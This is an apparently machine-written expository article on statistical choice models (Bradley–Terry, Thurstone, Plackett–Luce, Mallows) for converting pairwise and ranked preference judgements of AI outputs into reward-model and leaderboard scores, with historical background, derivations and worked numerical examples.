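# Modelling preference rankings of AI outputs with choice models

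## Judgements of AI outputs and what a choice model does with them

A choice model is a statistical model of how people pick among options. Economists have used choice models to forecast demand for cars and trains, and psychologists have used them to study how people tell similar things apart. AI developers now show people two or more outputs from an AI system, ask which is best, and fit a choice model that converts the answers into numerical scores. The scores can guide the system's further training or rank it against its competitors on a leaderboard. Most of this work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the judge may also be a language model.

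### One prompt, four responses

A prompt is whatever a user types in. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among the answers of different language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is, and the dataset pairs two answers to it, A and B below. C and D were made up to fill out the set.

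- A: Jacob Zuma.
- B: Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, with a reminder that political positions change and a suggestion to check a current source.
- C: Cyril Ramaphosa.
- D: The president is Cyril Ramaphosa.

Each of these is a *response*, and whoever judges them, person or model, is a *rater*. The judgement can take several forms.

| Form of judgement | Example | What the answer leaves open |
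| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | B is better than A | By how much, and whether either is any good |
| Tie | C and D are equally good | Whether the rater sees no difference or can't decide |
| Graded comparison | B is much better than A | Whether "much" means the same to every rater |
| Best choice from a set | B is the best of the four | The order of A, C and D |
| Full ranking | B, then C, then D, then A | The size of the gaps |
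| Rating of one response | B gets 4 out of 5 | Whether another rater's 4 means the same |

The interface determines which of these judgements a rater can give. Lambert gives examples in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models. Image generators let users pick one of several pictures. Some research demos offer only a thumbs up or down. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response even when two were as close as C and D. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected response. Ranking four responses gives six such pairs, and choosing only the best gives three.

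### Why developers ask for comparisons

Ratings bring calibration problems, as Stanford University's *Conclusion* to a textbook on learning from human preferences points out: one rater's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. A comparison avoids much of this because the rater judges both responses in the same mood and by the same standards. A rating would carry more information than a comparison if raters used the scale consistently, but often they don't.

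Statisticians had faced the problem in food tasting. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends paired comparisons for experiments with no natural measuring scale, and adds that tasters judge more easily and tire less when they have few samples at once.

The standard reference in AI is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people compare short video clips of their behaviour. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they report this from experience and give no figure. In a related experiment, a program with access to the true score stood in for the human rater. On the robot tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the scores varied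 so much in scale. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the scores to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better. So comparisons can help even when the rater is perfectly consistent, though not on every task.

Comparisons are also easier to collect than the main alternative, model answers that people write for the system to imitate. Many people who could not write a good poem can tell which of two poems is better. But comparisons don't show how good a response is in absolute terms. "B is better than A" can be true whether both responses are excellent or both are dreadful, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

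### From judgements to scores

A choice model starts from the assumption that the rater attaches some value to each response, which nobody observes directly. This is the response's *latent utility*, written $u_i$ for response $i$. If raters simply picked the response with the higher utility, the same question would always get the same answer. It doesn't, so a *random utility model* adds noise. The rater picks whichever response has the highest $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random amount. For two responses this gives

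$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = P(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_j) = F(u_i - u_j).$$

The *link function* $F$ turns a difference in utility into a probability of being preferred. If the noise on the two responses is independent and has the same distribution, equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as the difference grows. Adding ten to every utility changes no prediction, because only the difference matters.

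The shape of $F$ depends on the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the cumulative normal curve. Noise that follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, gives the logistic curve. The result is then the Bradley–Terry model, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). The two curves are so alike that the choice between them rarely matters in practice. Bradley cites a comparison on test data about typewriter carbon paper and concludes that the models give very similar results.

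Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded judgements most probable, and these fitted utilities are the scores. Calculating them does not require raters to actually have utilities. McFadden (1976) warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that people can use, or misuse, formulas of this family without any theory of choice behind them. A good fit shows that the scores summarise the votes well, but it is much weaker evidence that raters have anything like utilities in their heads.

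Developers need scores for responses that no rater has seen, so to train an AI system they first train a *reward model*. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, trained so that differences between its numbers predict the raters' choices. ("Reward" is what choice modellers call utility. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and feedback.) The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, but the best-known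 of them still assumes the same link between utilities and choices.

### Where the models came from

All of these ingredients except the neural networks are decades old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. He defined his scale so that these impressions follow a normal curve, then used how often people preferred one specimen to another to estimate how far apart the two lie on the scale.

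The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a close relative of this model to rank chess players who had not all met equally often. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) gave every player a positive strength and set a player's chance of winning equal to that player's share of the two opponents' combined strength. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924, but the paper drew little attention. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates the paper a year earlier than the journal record does, describes a field that lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952, apparently unaware of Zermelo's work. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, and one of their examples concerns roast pork. In the 1960s, United States chess adopted Arpad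 Elo's rating system, which rests on the same model.

Both lines of work dealt with pairs. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, the psychologist Duncan Luce modelled choice from sets of any size, starting from an axiom rather than from a distribution of noise, as Thurstone had. Luce's axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive worth and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total worth in the set, as the documentation of the software package PlackettLuce explains. In work circulated in 1972 and published in 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden developed the corresponding model of choice from a set, the multinomial logit, into a method for studying economic decisions. Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models* that McFadden used such models to predict demand for the San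 Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system in advance. McFadden shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his theory of discrete choice. In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) defined a probability for every possible ordering of a set of objects and applied the results to election votes. The version that now carries both his name and Luce's treats a ranking as a series of best choices, each made from the options that remain.

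Christiano and colleagues extended the pairwise model to training large neural networks. Others had earlier trained small systems on human rankings, mostly with hand-coded features. On most of the simulated robot tasks in the 2017 experiments, training on about 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no scoring formula.

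Earlier uses of the model scored only the items that had been compared. To analyse a taste test, for example, Bradley fitted four numbers to 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, and the numbers apply only to those versions. Christiano and colleagues fitted a network that computes a score from a clip's content, so it could also score clips that nobody had compared. Every reward model for language does the same with text, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made the approach famous in 2022.

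### Two readings of a split vote

Suppose 100 raters each compare responses B and C once, and 70 prefer B. With a logistic link, that split corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.85. Two different situations can produce this same vote.

Every rater may find B slightly better and choose it about seven times in ten, in which case the 30 who chose C just happened to favour it that day. Alternatively, 70 raters may value the reminder to check a current source while 30 find it clutter, and none of them would ever answer differently. Random utility models allow for both explanations, since the noise term $\varepsilon_i$ can represent either one rater's passing fluctuations or fixed differences between raters.

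Asking each rater the same question again would separate the two cases, which a single round cannot do. If the split is noise within each rater, a rater's two answers will match only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, assuming the answers are independent). If it is variation between raters with fixed preferences, they will always match. The difference matters for what a developer should do next. If the split is noise, polling more people and following the majority corrects mistakes. If raters have different preferences, following the majority overrules 30 people who made no mistake, and the gap of 0.85 reflects how many raters prefer each output rather than any individual's preference.

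From the start, Thurstone distinguished a single observer who judges the same pair repeatedly (Case I) from a group whose members each judge it once (Case II). He thought extending Case I to Case II was safe enough for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting, and he did so on the condition that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen.

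The roast pork data show what happens when that condition fails. Two tasters each compared meat from pigs on three diets, five times for every pair of diets, so each diet came up ten times per taster. The first taster chose diet 1 once and the other two diets seven times each. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10, and Bradley's test on them gives a statistic of about 1.1, well short of the 6 or so needed for evidence of any preference at the usual 5% level. Anyone who saw only the pooled data would conclude that diet makes no detectable difference. But the test for disagreement between the tasters gives a value above 8. Both readings apply here, because the tasters have different preferences and the second is also not fully consistent, passing over their favourite diet in three of its ten comparisons.

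Standard practice in AI relies on the first reading, mostly without arguing for it. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual preference model assumes all raters share one mechanism of choice, and they warn that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the scores. Christiano and colleagues went further in the same direction by building in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. That is a sensible correction for mistakes, but it doesn't account for a rater who sincerely prefers the other clip.

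### Scoring responses and scoring systems

A reward model scores responses, but the same mathematics can also score whole AI systems. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because both come from people comparing two pieces of text.

The best-known example of the latter is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website where visitors compare two systems' responses to a prompt and vote for one or declare a tie. In a leaderboard of this sort, the AI systems are the players in Zermelo's tournament, each vote is a game, and the fitted model has one number per system. A reward model, by contrast, has no fixed list of players and must give a number to any response to any prompt, including text that the policy will write only later in training.

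A score's meaning depends on whether it applies to a single response or a whole system. In the example above, a reward model could place B over C for this one question. A leaderboard score averages over all the prompts visitors submitted and the different responses a system gives to the same prompt. If one system is better at code and another at poetry, their order can depend on how many visitors ask for each, even if neither the systems nor anyone's tastes change. For reward models, raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their judgements alone do not determine whether a score of 2 on a question about South Africa is better or worse than a score of 2 on a request for a poem.

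## Scoring responses from pairwise choices

### From noise to a formula

The noise distribution in a random utility model determines its link function. Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry model, and normal noise gives Thurstone's.

The Gumbel case takes one integral. A standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Write $\pi_i$ for $e^{u_i}$. The noisy utility of response $i$ then falls below $x$ with probability $F_i(x) = \exp(-\pi_i e^{-x})$, and its density is $f_i(x) = \pi_i e^{-x}\exp(-\pi_i e^{-x})$. The rater picks $i$ whenever the noisy utility of $j$ lands below that of $i$, so

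$$P(i \succ j) = \int F_j(x)\, f_i(x)\, dx = \int \pi_i e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(\pi_i+\pi_j)e^{-x}\big)\, dx = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

The exponents add, so the integrand is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ times the density of another Gumbel variable. The density integrates to 1, which leaves $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. This is Zermelo's formula for chess players, with $\pi_i = e^{u_i}$ as the strength. It equals $\sigma(u_i-u_j)$, the logistic function of the utility gap. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response to the second.

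If the noise terms are normal, their difference is also normal. If that difference has variance 1, then $P(i \succ j) = \Phi(u_i-u_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fixing the variance doesn't restrict the model, because choices depend only on the size of the utilities relative to the noise. Doubling every utility and every noise term, for example, changes no choice.

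*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the formula. One of them, from 1967, offers a psychological reason for choosing between the two kinds of noise. Suppose a person's impression of an item comes from many small stimuli. The impression follows a normal curve if it is the average of those stimuli, and usually a Gumbel curve if it is the strongest of them. It is hard to say which better describes somebody reading two chatbot answers, but the choice makes little difference.

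### Two 70% preferences

If raters shown three responses to a new prompt prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, a choice model can predict how often they would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared that pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, each of the two score gaps is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.847$, so the gap from A to C is about 1.695 and the predicted preference for A is $\sigma(1.695)$, or about 84.5%. In Thurstone's model, each gap is $\Phi^{-1}(0.7) \approx 0.524$, so the sum is 1.049 and the prediction is 85.3%. It would take roughly 8,000 votes on A against C to put the two predictions two standard errors apart.

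Much stranger noise moves the answer only a little further:

| Link function | Predicted preference for A over C |
| --- | --- |
| Cauchy noise (tails so heavy that the variance is infinite) | 81% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 84.5% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 85.3% |
| Straight line | 90% |

All four rows assume that A, B and C sit on a single scale where gaps add up, and this assumption matters far more than the choice of curve. Without it, the two 70% figures only loosely limit the share of raters who prefer A to C. If each rater instead has a fixed ranking of the three, that share could be anything from 40% to 100%. It is 40% if four raters in ten rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers C to A, so the majority preferences go in a circle.

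The single scale is still often a good approximation. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses the choices of 303 Vienna students who compared six foreign universities in pairs. With each "no preference" counted as half a vote for either side, 65.7% preferred London to Paris and 71.9% preferred Paris to Stockholm. Adding these two gaps on the scale predicts that 83.1% would prefer London to Stockholm with the logistic link, and 83.8% with the normal link. The actual figure was 85.6%, within sampling error of both predictions.

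The choice of link function matters more for rare upsets. In a chain of five responses, each beating the next 70% of the time, the last should beat the first 3.3% of the time under Bradley–Terry but only 1.8% under Thurstone. The bpcs software package for analysing paired comparisons uses Bradley–Terry partly because it is easier to compute (*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package*, 2021).

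### Fitting the scores

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times raters preferred $i$ to $j$, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of times they compared the two. If the judgements are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is, up to a constant,

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i<j} \big[ w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j) + w_{ji} \log \sigma(u_j - u_i) \big].$$

Maximum-likelihood fitting means choosing the scores that make this as large as possible. Its slope with respect to one score is

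$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[ w_{ij} - n_{ij}\, \sigma(u_i - u_j) \big],$$

which is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won minus the number that the current scores predict. A response that has won more than predicted needs a higher score. At the maximum the slopes are all zero, so the model reproduces every response's total wins exactly. The function is concave, so a method that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

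The fit therefore depends only on the comparison counts $n_{ij}$ and each response's total wins, not on which responses it beat. Hamilton and colleagues give a proof from 1963 that Bradley–Terry is the only model of this kind for which total wins contain all the information about the scores. This is an argument for the logistic link, though it concerns how the data can be summarised rather than how people choose.

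An option's results against third parties can outweigh a head-to-head majority. Among the Vienna students, St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134, with 25 undecided, yet the scores put Barcelona slightly ahead. Each university took part in 1,515 comparisons against the same opponents, and Barcelona collected 708.5 wins to St. Gallen's 703. That gap is far too small to support any conclusion about the universities themselves.

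There are several ways to do the climbing, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, review them. Zermelo's own method starts from arbitrary strengths $\gamma_i = e^{u_i}$ and repeatedly replaces each one with

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}.$$

A 2023 rearrangement of the same equations usually converges much faster. Gradient ascent also works. The Elo update in chess is a version of it that uses one game at a time, changing a player's rating in proportion to the result minus the expected result.

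### When the data fix the scores

Only differences between scores matter, so software sets the overall level by making the scores sum to zero or by fixing one score at zero, as Cattelan does with Stockholm. For the same reason, researchers can't merge two studies of, say, soft drinks unless at least one drink appears in both, because each study determines only the differences among its own drinks' scores.

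Even connected data can fail to give finite scores. If A wins all ten of its comparisons, the predicted number of wins is below ten for any finite score, so raising the score always improves the fit and the best-fitting score is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that the best-fitting scores are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. When this condition fails, analysts add a penalty on large scores or a prior distribution, and some priors are equivalent to adding a few made-up comparisons to the data.

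When there are many responses, the condition can be met by comparing a small fraction of the possible pairs. If an analyst picks pairs at random from $n$ responses, theory surveyed by Fang and colleagues shows that all $n$ scores become accurate together, as $n$ grows, once the number of pairs is of the order of $n \log n$. This is also about the number needed to connect the responses at all. For 1,000 responses, that means some multiple of 3,500 pairs out of the 499,500 possible.

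AI leaderboards easily satisfy this condition. The Chatbot Arena dataset in the survey has 136,000 comparisons among 53 systems. Data for reward models do not satisfy it. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears once. If each response had its own score, nearly every winner's score would go to plus infinity and every loser's to minus infinity. A reward model avoids this by computing all scores with one shared function of the text, so a comparison under one prompt also affects scores under others.

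### What comparison data encode

So far the scores have been taken for granted, and the only question was how to find them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. A preference dataset is a pile of triplets, each holding a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. For a given prompt, let $t_{ij}$ be the proportion of its triplets in which response $i$ won and response $j$ lost. The preference distribution is then

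$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{t_{ij}}{t_{ij} + t_{ji}}.$$

This is the share of triplets comparing $i$ with $j$ in which $i$ wins. It is defined for any dataset, however the raters made their choices, and it does not depend on how often the pair appears.

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these shares only if the odds split into one factor per response. Pukdee and colleagues prove that suitable scores exist exactly when one can give each response a positive number $h_i$ such that

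$$\frac{t_{ij}}{t_{ji}} = \frac{h_i}{h_j}$$

for every pair in the data. The score is then $u_i = \log h_i$. The proof is short, because the left side is the odds that $i$ beats $j$, and under Bradley–Terry those odds are $e^{u_i}$ divided by $e^{u_j}$.

The condition is demanding because Bradley–Terry has to generate all 1,378 pairwise probabilities among 53 systems from only 52 free parameters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, that the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. In the earlier example, where A is preferred to B and B to C 70% of the time each, an exact score exists only if A is preferred to C 84.5% of the time. If nobody compares A with C, there is no loop, so the model fits perfectly without being tested.

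There is one way of making data for which the condition always holds. Suppose that, for each prompt, winners come from one distribution $p_+$ and losers come independently from another, $p_-$. Then $t_{ij} = p_+(i)\,p_-(j)$, the odds factorise, and the score is

$$u_i = \log \frac{p_+(i)}{p_-(i)}.$$

For instance, if one response makes up 40% of winners and 10% of losers, while another makes up 20% of each, their scores are $\log 4$ and 0, so the first should win 80% of their comparisons. It does, because it beats the second in 8% of all triplets (0.4 × 0.2) and loses to it in 2% (0.2 × 0.1).

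This is close to what happens when developers build comparisons by having a strong model write the winners and a weak one write the losers. Bradley–Terry is then the right model of the data, but its score measures how much more likely a response is to have come from the strong model than from the weak one. That may or may not measure quality, because nobody has judged the responses and the strong model's stylistic habits raise the score as surely as accuracy does.

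Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for Bradley–Terry to fit, but not necessary. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that if Bradley–Terry fits a preference distribution, then some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preferences, but the actual dataset need not be that one. When two responses come from the same language model and a rater with true Bradley–Terry preferences picks one, the winner and the loser are generally dependent, because the rater chose between them. A failed independence test is therefore a reason to look more closely, for example when annotators produce each winner by editing the loser, but it doesn't prove that Bradley–Terry is wrong.

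### What a misspecified fit recovers

Bradley–Terry scores can still be fitted when the condition fails, but the model is then misspecified. Pukdee and colleagues work out what the scores mean in that case by rearranging the training loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}})$ over the triplets.

They first group the triplets by pair, putting those where $i$ beat $j$ together with those where $j$ beat $i$. Each pair then contributes its share of the data multiplied by

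$$-\omega \log q - (1-\omega)\log(1-q),$$

where $\omega$ is short for $\omega_{ij}$, the actual preference for $i$ over $j$, and $q = \sigma(u_i-u_j)$ is the fitted one. This expression is a cross-entropy, and it equals the entropy of $\omega$, which the scores cannot affect, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(\omega \,\|\, q) = \omega \log\frac{\omega}{q} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q}.$$

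The divergence is zero when $q = \omega$ and positive otherwise. Minimising the training loss therefore means minimising the average divergence between actual and fitted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted scores reproduce the actual preferences exactly if any scores can. Otherwise, they give the nearest Bradley–Terry preferences, which statisticians call a projection.

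The weighting has practical consequences. Suppose that raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 60%. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. But the odds don't factorise, since the first two figures would require almost 92% for A over C. Solving the equations for two ways of collecting the data gives:

| Preference | Raters | Fit, equal numbers for each pair | Fit, ten times as many A–B comparisons |
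| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 76% |

When raters compare every pair equally often, B ranks first even though most raters prefer A to B, because B wins more comparisons in total. Ordering by average win rate in this way is the Borda rule from voting theory, which matters again when raters disagree. If raters compare A and B more than three times as often as the other pairs, A ranks first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Unlimited data would not settle the order, because each fit is already the one that infinitely many comparisons would produce.

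Xing constructs a similar case and suggests that it might arise from raters' limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by how easily a rater can see that difference. If all differences are equally easy to see, this only rescales the scores. If some are easier to see than others, the log-odds for A over B and B over C generally no longer sum to those for A over C. For example, B and C might be alike except for a wrong date in C, which raters catch at once, while A is a different sort of answer whose advantage over C takes effort to see. A vote near 50–50 can then mean that two responses are about equally good or that raters missed something important, and one cannot tell which from the votes alone. Xing also reports that Chatbot Arena votes depart from any single scale by more than sampling noise would explain, a result that belongs with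 the evidence on circular preferences.

Defining the score differently can remove its dependence on comparison counts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the scores whose differences best fit the actual log-odds by least squares, with every pair weighted equally. In the example above, this puts B over A at 61% however the comparisons are distributed. However, this definition does not restore the majority order, and it gives a rarely compared pair, whose log-odds are poorly known, as much influence as any other.

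Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result with simulated data. They began with preferences that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, then shifted them slightly in a circle, towards the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores did not change. They trained networks on both versions, using 128 to 131,072 triplets. With the most data, the typical error in the scores was about 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the altered ones, down from about 0.25 in both cases. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones, a difference that a developer could not have detected from the scores alone.

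### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues find that, when Bradley–Terry scores exist, how well a finite dataset recovers their order depends on two properties. One is the margin of a pair, which is the true gap between its two scores. A fitted model orders the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so the error can be larger when the margin is wide.

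Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter at test time. The connectivity $\lambda$ is the smallest value of a ratio, taken over all pairs of scoring functions that the network could represent. The numerator is the average squared difference between the score gaps the two functions assign to the training pairs, and the denominator is the variance of the difference between the functions over the test responses. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two functions can agree on almost everything in the training data and still disagree about the test responses. When each response has its own free score, $\lambda$ reduces to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. For three responses, spreading the comparisons evenly over all three pairs gives a connectivity of 3, while comparing only A–B and B–C gives 1.5.

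The two properties combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot \text{complexity}}{k^2 \lambda}.$$

The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks with more data. Because $D$ is an unspecified constant, a developer cannot use the bound to calculate how many comparisons are needed.

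The simulations used 16 items as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network generated the true scores. In one simulation, the researchers kept the true order of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the narrowest gaps. This raised accuracy substantially when data were scarce, mostly on the pairs whose scores had been closest. The advantage faded as the amount of data grew.

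Another experiment kept the scores fixed and changed where the losers came from. Connectivity peaked at about 4 when losers were close to a random draw. It dropped to 0.03 when almost all losers were very bad responses and to 0.006 when almost all were very good ones. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide. This counts against a rule of always collecting close contests or always collecting easy ones.

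The results on real data are more tentative. The team trained four linear scoring layers on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They then tested all four on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, which consists of general-purpose requests. A separate reward model supplied the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
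| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but still beat the two safety-focused datasets. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. That is plausible, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The absolute values also look odd. Training and test comparisons from the same distribution have a connectivity of 1 by definition, yet UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against its own test set, probably because 10,000 comparisons are too few to estimate a worst case over thousands of embedding dimensions. The measure may still help to rank candidate datasets before training,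 but the real-data experiment is too small to show how reliably.

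## Learning from a best choice or a ranking among several responses

Choosing the best of four responses, or ranking all four, gives more information about their scores than a single comparison between two, but using that information requires a model of how people choose from more than two options.

### From one choice to a full ranking

The multinomial logit extends Bradley–Terry to a choice from a set $S$. If each response has a latent utility plus independent Gumbel noise, the integral from the pairwise case works as before, with one more factor for each extra rival. The probability that the rater picks response $i$ is

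$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}.$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have worths ($e^{u}$) of 3, 2 and 1. Raters then pick A 1/2 of the time, B 1/3 and C 1/6. If C is not available, they pick A 3/5 of the time and B 2/5. The odds of A against B are 3 to 2 in both cases, as Luce's axiom requires.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices, each from the responses that remain. Write $\sigma(1)$ for the response in first place, $\sigma(2)$ for the one in second place, and so on down to $\sigma(K)$. The probability of the ranking is then

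$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{u_{\sigma(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_{\sigma(j)}}}.$$

For the order A, B, C, the first choice has probability 3/6 and the second has probability 2/3, since only B and C remain. The last choice is forced, so the ranking has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the rater ranks only their top two or three responses, the product includes only those choices.

In a random utility model, the rater forms one noisy impression of each response and sorts them. If the noise is Gumbel, this gives the same ranking probabilities as a series of separate choices, with new impressions formed before every pick. To see why, let $W_i$ be the noisy utility of response $i$. Then $e^{-W_i}$ behaves like the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays, with the response's worth as the decay rate, and the highest utility corresponds to the first atom to decay. How long an atom has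 already survived doesn't affect how much longer it will last, so after each decay the remaining atoms behave as if the clock had just started. With normal noise the two procedures differ, and a ranking's probability has no simple product formula.

### The Mallows model

Some ranking models do without utilities. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, contrast utility-based choice models with rank-based ones, which depend only on the order of the items. The best-known rank-based model, the Mallows model, starts from a central ranking $\mu_0$ and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

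$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu_0,\mu)}}{\sum_{\mu'} \phi^{\,d(\mu_0,\mu')}}.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between rankings, and the dispersion $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\phi$ means that raters rarely stray far from the central order. A common distance is Kendall's, which counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The table compares the two models for three responses. The Plackett–Luce worths are 3, 2 and 1, and the Mallows model has central order A, B, C and $\phi = 1/2$.

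| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Distance from A, B, C | Mallows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 33.3% | 0 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 16.7% | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 25.0% | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 8.3% | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 10.0% | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 6.7% | 3 | 4.8% |

Under Plackett–Luce, raters swap A and B more often than B and C, because A and B are closer in worth. In this Mallows model, the two swaps are equally likely, because each reverses one pair. This model therefore cannot represent that A is only slightly better than B while C is far behind.

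The models also give different probabilities for pairs. These Mallows raters prefer A to B two thirds of the time and B to C two thirds of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they would then prefer A to C 80% of the time, but they actually do so 76% of the time. So a Bradley–Terry model can be misspecified even when every rater starts from the same central order.

A central ranking covers only the responses in it, so it can't be used to score new text. Tang and Feng avoid this problem in RCPO, their method for training a policy on rankings, by taking the central ranking from scores that the policy implies.

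### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers often collect rankings but fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to pairs of responses instead of fitting a ranking model. They get these pairs by *rank breaking*, which *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) defines as replacing a ranking with all its pairwise comparisons and treating each one as independent. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

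The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. With worths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, three separate comparisons would form a cycle 20% of the time, which can't happen in a ranking. The pairs are also correlated because a rater's impression of A affects every comparison that involves A. With the same worths, A beats C in 75% of all rankings, but in 83% of the rankings where A beats B.

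Rank breaking still finds the right scores given enough data, provided that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce and the developer keeps every pair. This is because each pair, taken alone, has exactly its Bradley–Terry probability. Keeping only some of the pairs can spoil this. For the same three responses, the share of the retained A–C comparisons that A wins depends on the rule for keeping them:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A beats C |
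| --- | --- |
| All pairs | 75% |
| The top response against each of the others | 75% |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 69% |
| The top response against the bottom one only | 83% |

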